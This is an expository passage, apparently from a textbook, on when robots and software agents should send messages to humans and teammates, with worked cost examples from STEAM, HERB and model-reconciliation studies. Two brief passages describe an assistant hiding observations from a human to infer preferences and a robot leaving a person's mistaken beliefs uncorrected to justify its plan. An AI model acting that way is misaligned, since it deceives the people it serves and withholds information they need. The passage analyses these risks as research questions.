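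The display also made users' inaction informative. If someone can see that the robot is 90% sure they want the fork and they stop steering, they are probably agreeing. Hoegerman and colleagues had the robot assume that users are less willing to steer when the displayed belief is right, so it treats continued steering as disagreement. In a second study with a real robot arm, this version did better than either the display or the learning alone.

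### Actions in place of a missing channel

Using actions as messages can also take information away from someone. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines this mathematically, using games where an assistant serves a human without fully knowing their preferences and can affect what the human observes. If the human chooses whatever gives the best immediate reward, the assistant's best move may be to hide something, because the resulting choice reveals a preference. In an invented example, a person always opens the newer of two reports, so the assistant never learns which format they like. Hiding the dates would reveal this, but the person might read an outdated report.

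The paper proves that this incentive disappears if the human plays optimally or has a channel for communicating preferences to the assistant. With such a channel, the assistant in the example could leave the dates visible and let the person say which format they prefer. The proof covers only this reason for interfering. An assistant may also hide things to convey its own private information, and a channel that carries only the human's preferences doesn't give it another way to do that.

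## Deciding whether to speak when the human's beliefs are uncertain

MEGA and expectation-aware planning both assume that the robot knows what the commander believes. In a real rescue, the robot would often be unsure. If a firefighter has already radioed that rubble blocks the corridor, a message from the robot would interrupt the commander needlessly. But if nobody has and the robot stays silent, people could go the wrong way.

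Suppose there is a 60% chance that the commander doesn't know about the rubble. If the commander doesn't know, a search team will waste ten minutes in the corridor. Sending the message delays the rescue by two minutes. Staying silent wastes an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6 minutes, which is longer than that delay, so the robot should speak.

To put this generally, let $\tau$ be the probability that the other person lacks the fact, $C_{mt}$ the loss if they lack it and nobody tells them, and $C_c$ the cost of the message. The robot should speak when

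$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c.$$

The left-hand side is the *value of communication*, the expected gain from sending a message now, before subtracting the message's cost. With these figures, the robot should speak whenever τ is above 0.2. Unlike MEGA's formula, this rule can take into account the mistakes the commander might make because they don't know the fact.

### STEAM's helicopter pilots

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) applies this rule in STEAM, a general program for teamwork among software agents. Some of the agents piloted simulated helicopters in military training exercises. Before STEAM, the developers had written separate instructions for each situation where the pilots needed to coordinate, and they kept finding ones they had missed. In one case, a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another,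 a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle but told nobody, so the company planned a needless detour around it.

STEAM instead commits each agent to making sure its teammates know when a shared task has succeeded, failed or become pointless. Reporting every such change would take many messages, which can be dangerous in hostile territory. The agent therefore compares reporting the change with staying silent. Let $B$ be the team's reward for ending the task together.

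- If the agent speaks, its teammates learn the fact and the team gets $B - C_c$.
- If it stays silent, the team gets $B$ when everyone already knows and $B - C_{mt}$ when someone doesn't, which averages $B - \tau C_{mt}$.

$B$ cancels out, which leaves the rule above. In clear weather, a pilot doesn't report reaching a waypoint, because the others can probably tell and little harm follows if they can't. The others can probably see an enemy tank too, but the pilot reports it anyway because the penalty is high if they miss it.

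An agent may also be unsure of the fact itself. STEAM's fuller decision tree adds $\delta$, the probability that an event really does end the shared task, and $C_n$, the nuisance cost of a false alarm. The agent announces that the task is over when

$$\delta \cdot \tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c + (1-\delta)\,C_n.$$

The agent can also send a weaker message, warning that something may threaten the task. A warning carries no nuisance penalty, but it helps the team slightly less than definite news.

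In the rescue example, suppose the robot's camera shows a shape in the corridor that has a 50% chance of being rubble. Falsely reporting rubble would waste eight minutes by keeping everyone out of an open corridor, while warning that there might be rubble would waste half a minute because the commander would have to allow for both possibilities.

| What the robot does | Message | False alarm or vagueness | Commander not knowing | Average loss |
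|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3 | 3 minutes |
| Reports a blocked corridor | 2 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0 | 6 minutes |
| Warns of a possible blockage | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 minutes |

The warning is best here. With the other figures unchanged, the robot should stay silent if the chance of rubble is below about 42% and make a definite report if it is above about 94%.

STEAM uses much coarser values, rating each quantity only as low, medium or high. The designers supply the costs. The agents estimate τ by assuming that teammates in the same place can see the same things, and by using some knowledge of who can hear which radio channel.

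### What selective communication saved

Tambe compared three teams. Balanced agents followed the rule, cautious agents always communicated, and reckless agents spoke only when the penalty for a misunderstanding was high. Four helicopters flew an attack mission under six sets of conditions, including poor visibility, a higher cost of communicating, and radio channels that more of the team could hear.

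The balanced and cautious teams completed the mission under all six conditions. The cautious team sent 10 to 20 times as many messages and didn't cut back when the cost of communication rose or messages became less necessary. The balanced team did cut back, and its pilots started to report waypoints when visibility was poor. The reckless team failed even under normal conditions. It got stuck on the way to its battle position because nobody sent a message that the others probably needed but whose omission carried only a medium penalty.

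With more than six helicopters, the cautious team's simulation could no longer run in real time. All the agents in a team shared one 1990s workstation, so this limit partly reflects how much computing the messages took.

In a second kind of mission, escorting transport helicopters, the reckless team succeeded with only one or two messages, far fewer than the balanced team sent, so some of the balanced team's messages were evidently unnecessary. But when the transports arrived late, the reckless team went wrong and the balanced team coped. An agent can't tell beforehand which of its messages will turn out to be unnecessary, so it's reasonable to send some unnecessary ones for the sake of reliability. It's less clear whether STEAM sent more of them than it had to.

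### When messages are free, costly or impossible

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, set up a mathematical framework to answer that question. At each step, every agent observes something, may send a message, takes in the messages from the others and then acts. All the agents want the same thing, and their reward has two parts:

$$R(s, a, \sigma) = R_A(s, a) + R_\Sigma(s, \sigma).$$

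$R_A$ is the reward for the team's actions $a$ in state $s$, and $R_\Sigma$ is the reward for its messages $\sigma$, which is zero or negative. A message can therefore increase the total reward only by leading to better actions later. The formulas with an inexplicability penalty, by contrast, penalize the agent for puzzling the commander even if this doesn't change what the commander does.

Pynadath and Tambe then worked out how hard it is to find the best policy, meaning a complete set of instructions for when to speak and how to act.

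| What the agents can observe | No messages | Messages at a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent can observe everything | P | P | P |
| They can observe everything between them | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Even between them, they miss something | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| They can observe nothing | NP | NP | NP |

A program can solve problems in P in a time that grows fairly slowly with the number of possible states. Solutions to problems in NP are quick to check but may be slow to find. The NEXP entries are the hardest in the table, and no program can solve all such problems in a time that grows as slowly as for P. (Each entry means that the problem is among the hardest in its class.)

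Free messages help so much because the agents can report everything they observe at every step, and Pynadath and Tambe prove that no other messaging policy can do better. The team can then plan as if it were one agent with everybody's sensors. Without messages, each agent has to choose actions that work well whatever the others may have seen.

The problem is no easier when messages have a cost than when there are no messages, because the table's column for costly messages covers every possible cost, including costs so high that nobody would send anything. A particular team with low-cost messages may have a much easier problem than the table suggests.

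The results for free messages apply better to teams of robots than to a robot and a commander. Two robots with a good radio link can share everything they see with almost no overhead, but every message to a commander takes up some of the commander's attention.

### Now, later or never

Finding the best policy is usually impractical, so Pynadath and Tambe also derived a simpler test. Suppose an agent has just learned that the team has achieved its goal. It calculates the team's expected reward for the rest of the task if it reports this now, and the expected reward if it never does. It speaks if the first is at least as high as the second.

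This test is more accurate than STEAM's rule but takes far longer to compute, because it covers every possible sequence of future states and observations. With 10 states, 5 possible observations and 6 remaining steps, there are $50^6$, or about 16 billion, sequences. STEAM's rule takes the same short time however long the task is. According to Pynadath and Tambe, STEAM tends to send unnecessary messages in many kinds of task, including one that researchers had earlier treated as an exception.

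An agent can speak too early if it only compares speaking now with never speaking. Suppose the commander is on another call, and interrupting it now would delay the rescue by five minutes. The call will end in three minutes, and speaking then would delay the rescue by only two. The search team doesn't leave for the corridor until the tenth minute, so the message would still arrive in time. If never speaking would delay the rescue by six minutes on average, speaking now saves one minute, but waiting until the call ends saves four.

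An agent that looks only one minute ahead will speak too late. For the first eight minutes it expects no loss in the coming minute, so it stays silent. It sees a reason to speak only in the ninth minute, and if the message takes two minutes to reach the search team, the team will already have left.

Such an agent also handles small, steady losses badly. If the commander's ignorance wastes 0.3 minutes every minute, the loss in the coming minute never reaches the two-minute cost of a message, so the agent never speaks, even though its silence wastes six minutes over twenty minutes.

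A planner can avoid these mistakes by treating "wait and decide later" as a third option and looking far enough ahead to cover the time when the loss might occur. It should then allow for the chance that the link will fail while it waits.

### Carrying a table with HERB

STEAM and the team decision problem both assume that agents believe what their teammates report, but people may not. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, using an online task in which a person and HERB, the two-armed robot from the research on legible motion, carried a table out of a room.

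The participant and HERB could turn the table so that HERB faced either the door or the room. Facing the door was better because HERB's sensors could then detect the exit. Participants didn't know this, and the researchers started the table turned slightly the wrong way so that the worse choice looked closer. Participants clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The table didn't move if the participant and HERB tried to turn it in opposite directions.

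The robot had to estimate how willing its partner was to change direction. It started from data on earlier participants and updated the estimate after each disagreement. A partner who kept resisting was probably stubborn, and the robot eventually yielded, because people in pilot studies had lost trust in a robot that never gave way.

The planner's reward was 20 for the better position and 15 for the worse one, and each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.9. These figures show roughly when the robot should try again. If both positions are equally far away and the partner will switch with probability $p$, one more attempt is worthwhile when

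$$0.9\,[20p + 15(1-p)] > 15, \quad \text{so} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Speaking takes one step in this model, the same as a disagreement over the table, and carries no other penalty. The choice between words and actions therefore depends largely on which is more likely to change the partner's mind.

In the main experiment, 151 people each worked with one of three robots. All three could turn the table. One could also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", and another could explain why it was acting as it was.

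| What the robot could do | Participants who switched to the better position |
|---|---|
| Turn the table | 60% |
| Turn the table or state "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Turn the table or give a command | 100% |

The command did significantly better than either alternative. The difference between 79% and 60% could be due to chance.

Participants who gave in after the first disagreement never heard the robot speak, so the percentages understate the effect of speaking on the rest. If the three groups were otherwise alike, 40% of each group would have held out against actions alone, and commands persuaded all of these participants while the statement persuaded about half.

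Many participants doubted the statement. One commented that "he thinks that he knows better than me", and another wondered whether someone had programmed the robot to oppose them. Nikolaidis and colleagues suspected that "I think" made the robot sound unsure, so they had it tell 52 more people, "I know the best way of doing the task." Of these, 90% switched, up from 79%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and people still voiced doubts.

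Trust ratings for the robot that gave commands were equivalent to those for the silent robot, to within half a point on a five-point scale. The researchers couldn't show this equivalence for the robot that made statements, and concluded that it had failed to keep people's trust. The test doesn't quite support that conclusion, since failing to show that two ratings are equivalent doesn't show that one is lower.

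### If the listener doesn't believe the explanation

The statement in this experiment was a poor explanation. The robot claimed to have a good reason but didn't give it, so the statement contained no model difference. A robot that reported "I can't see the door if I face the room" might have done much better, and Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest trying this. They contrast their result with a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which drivers did better when the car told them about an obstacle ahead, which they could also see for themselves.

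Some participants who heard only a command came up with their own reason for it. One correctly guessed that the robot "wanted to see the doorway". Others may have obeyed without knowing why, and would presumably choose the wrong position again with another table. A command can therefore get a job done without correcting the person's mental model. The robot never gave a bad command in the study, so the results don't show whether people would have followed one just as readily.

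Model reconciliation assumes that the human believes every report. Once the robot reports that the wall has fallen, the planner adds the fact to its copy of the mental model as certain. If the commander believes the report only with probability $b$, the value of communication falls to $b\tau C_{mt}$. In the original rubble example, the message is then worth sending only if $b$ is above one third.

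Uncertainty about whether the human will believe the robot also counts against plans that need a lot of explaining. In the invented building, the robot must communicate two facts to justify going through the gap, but only one to justify taking the stairwell. If the commander has an 80% chance of believing each fact independently, the chance of accepting the route is 64% for the gap and 80% for the stairwell. The difference disappears if the commander trusts the robot completely or ignores everything it reports.

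A message that the listener can check may therefore be worth extra time. If a photograph of the rubble raises the chance that the listener believes the robot from 50% to 90%, it saves an average of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 minutes, and the robot should include it if doing so takes less extra time than that.

If the task will come up again, the robot can also let the person learn from a failed attempt. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that someone who sees the robot fail to find the exit may turn the table the better way next time. This wastes one trip but doesn't require the person to trust what the robot says. It would be too dangerous a way to teach a commander about a collapsing floor.

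### Estimating what someone believes

To use any of these rules, the robot needs a value for τ. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a planner that marks some facts in the mental model as uncertain and gives each one a probability. With $k$ uncertain facts, there are $2^k$ possible mental models. The *robustness* of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which the plan looks optimal after the explanation.

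Suppose there is a 40% chance that the commander knows about the rubble and, independently, a 10% chance that they know about the fallen wall. The robot plans to go through the gap.

| What the robot reports | The plan looks optimal if the commander already knows about | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | both | 4% |
| rubble | the wall | 10% |
| fallen wall | the rubble | 40% |
| both | neither fact is needed | 100% |

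An explanation with a robustness of 100% works for every mental model that the planner considers possible. To check this, the planner builds two models, one in which every uncertain fact makes the task as easy as possible and one in which every uncertain fact makes it as hard as possible. If the plan is optimal in the easy model and workable in the hard one, it is optimal in every possible model, because any better plan that the person might have in mind would also work in the easy model. With ten uncertain facts, the planner checks two models instead of 1,024.

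Explanations that cover every possibility tend to be too long. In the table above, reporting both facts has a 40% chance of telling the commander about rubble they already know about. In the textbook's example, the robot is unsure of four facts and has to send three messages, one of which tells the commander something they already knew, that clearing rubble takes a working hand. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such redundant information can annoy people and reduce their trust.

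Asking a question first can shorten an explanation or make it unnecessary. In another of their examples, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. The commander does know, so the robot's plan already looks optimal to the commander and needs no explanation.

Asking "Do you know that the corridor is blocked?" takes as much attention as reporting that it is, so some questions save less than they seem to. A question helps most when one answer settles several facts. Suppose the robot would otherwise send five messages, one for each fact, and there is a 50% chance that the commander has an updated map that shows all five. If the robot asks about the map first, it sends one question and an average of 2.5 messages, for a total of 3.5 instead of five.

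Sreedharan and colleagues' search for good questions adds the cost of the more convenient answer to a discounted cost of the less convenient one. With no discount, the planner counts both costs in full, so a question that might make the whole explanation unnecessary can still seem not worth asking. With a very heavy discount, the planner assumes that it will get the more convenient answer. Since the planner already has probabilities for the uncertain facts, using them to weight the two answers would seem more natural.

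They also raise an ethical difficulty. A robot could ask questions to find out which mistaken beliefs make its plan look good, and then leave those beliefs uncorrected. They say this may be lying by omission, but add that people also select which reasons to give when explaining things.

### Learning which steps look odd

The robot may not need an explicit model of the human's beliefs. In a method described by Sreedharan and colleagues, people judge whether individual steps in a plan make sense, both before and after they hear various facts about the robot. A program learns to predict these judgements. The planner then looks for the lowest-cost set of messages after which every step should make sense to the human.

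This extends the labels used in the first work on explicable plans, which didn't account for how a message might change someone's judgement. It works only if the robot's eventual users have expectations similar to those of the people who supplied the judgements. Fetch owners may be similar enough, since many of them will be surprised when the robot tucks in its arm. Commanders at different collapsed buildings have different maps, so one commander's judgements are harder to predict from another's.

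Requiring every step to make sense also magnifies small errors. If the program wrongly marks 5% of sensible steps as odd, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false mark in a plan of twenty sensible steps is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The robot would then give an unnecessary explanation in most such plans. Sreedharan and colleagues mention that a planner can treat the predicted judgements as one cost among others instead of a strict requirement, which would make it less sensitive to a single bad prediction.

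### A wheelchair robot that works from questions

People's questions reveal some of their beliefs. Someone who asks a robot "Why can't you pick up the greenish cup?" believes that there is such a cup and that the robot should be able to lift it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such questions, built for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. A language model compares the question with the robot's records and predicts where the person's beliefs differ from the robot's model.

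It checks for five possibilities:

- The robot doesn't know this kind of object at all.
- It knows the object but hasn't detected one in the room.
- It has never learned the action.
- It knows the action, but a precondition is missing. To pour from a bottle, for example, it must already be holding the bottle.
- There is no difference, and the robot can do what the person wants.

For the greenish cup, the language model finds "green_mug" in the robot's list of known objects but not in its record of the room. The robot then explains that it can't see the cup. The system looks only for the difference behind this question, so it doesn't need a full mental model.

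The person can also correct the robot. If the robot explains that it can't put a mug in the microwave because the door is closed, the person can reply that it's open, and the robot changes its record. Most work on model reconciliation assumes that the robot is right, even though a robot can misidentify objects. But the system doesn't check these corrections, so a mistaken person can make a correct record wrong.

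Besch and colleagues tested it on 40 situations, running each three times. It correctly explained missing objects every time and missing preconditions 78.8% of the time. Many of the errors came from names the language model misinterpreted. The robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. A small dictionary of unusual names raised the figure to 92.4%. The same language model did considerably worse with only the camera image and some general background, so access to the robot's records helped.

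These figures are less precise than they look. Only 11 of the situations involved missing preconditions, so the dictionary improved four or five answers out of 33. One of the researchers and the language model that had produced the answers marked them. Their marks agreed closely, but no users took part, so the study doesn't show whether users would find the explanations convincing.

The robot also explains only when asked. Its user will usually notice when it fails to pick up a cup, but the rescue commander may have no reason to ask, so waiting for a question can't replace an estimate of τ.

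### Explaining too much or too little

A language model can miss a difference between a person's words and the robot's records. In a preliminary test by Besch and colleagues, the model treated a greenish mug as part of the robot's record of the room because the record contained a green apple. After an error like this, the robot fails to explain what is actually wrong. The model can also overlook a match, and the robot then explains a difference that doesn't exist.

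How much such errors matter depends on whether they change the decision to speak. In the original rubble example, the robot should speak when τ is above 0.2.

| True chance that the commander doesn't know | Robot's estimate | What the robot does | Average loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | speaks | none |
| 10% | 60% | speaks unnecessarily | 2 − 1 = 1 minute |
| 60% | 10% | stays silent when it should speak | 6 − 2 = 4 minutes |

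A robot that sends an unnecessary message loses at most the message's cost, $C_c$, but one that wrongly stays silent can lose as much as $C_{mt} - C_c$, which is eight minutes here. A robot with no idea what the commander knows should therefore lean towards speaking if the commander's ignorance would cost more than twice as much as the message.

That advice works for one fact at a time. A robot that is unsure whether a person knows about each of forty changes in a building, and leans towards mentioning each one, will send forty messages and risk causing alarm fatigue.

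The robot can improve its estimate by watching what people do. Suppose a commander who knows about the rubble always sends teams another way, while one who doesn't know does so a quarter of the time for other reasons. If the robot starts with τ at 60% and sees one team avoid the corridor, τ falls to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.4} \approx 0.27,$$

so the message is still worth sending. After a second team avoids the corridor, τ is below 0.09 and the robot can stay silent. A team heading into the corridor would also settle the question, but the robot's message might then come too late to save the ten minutes.
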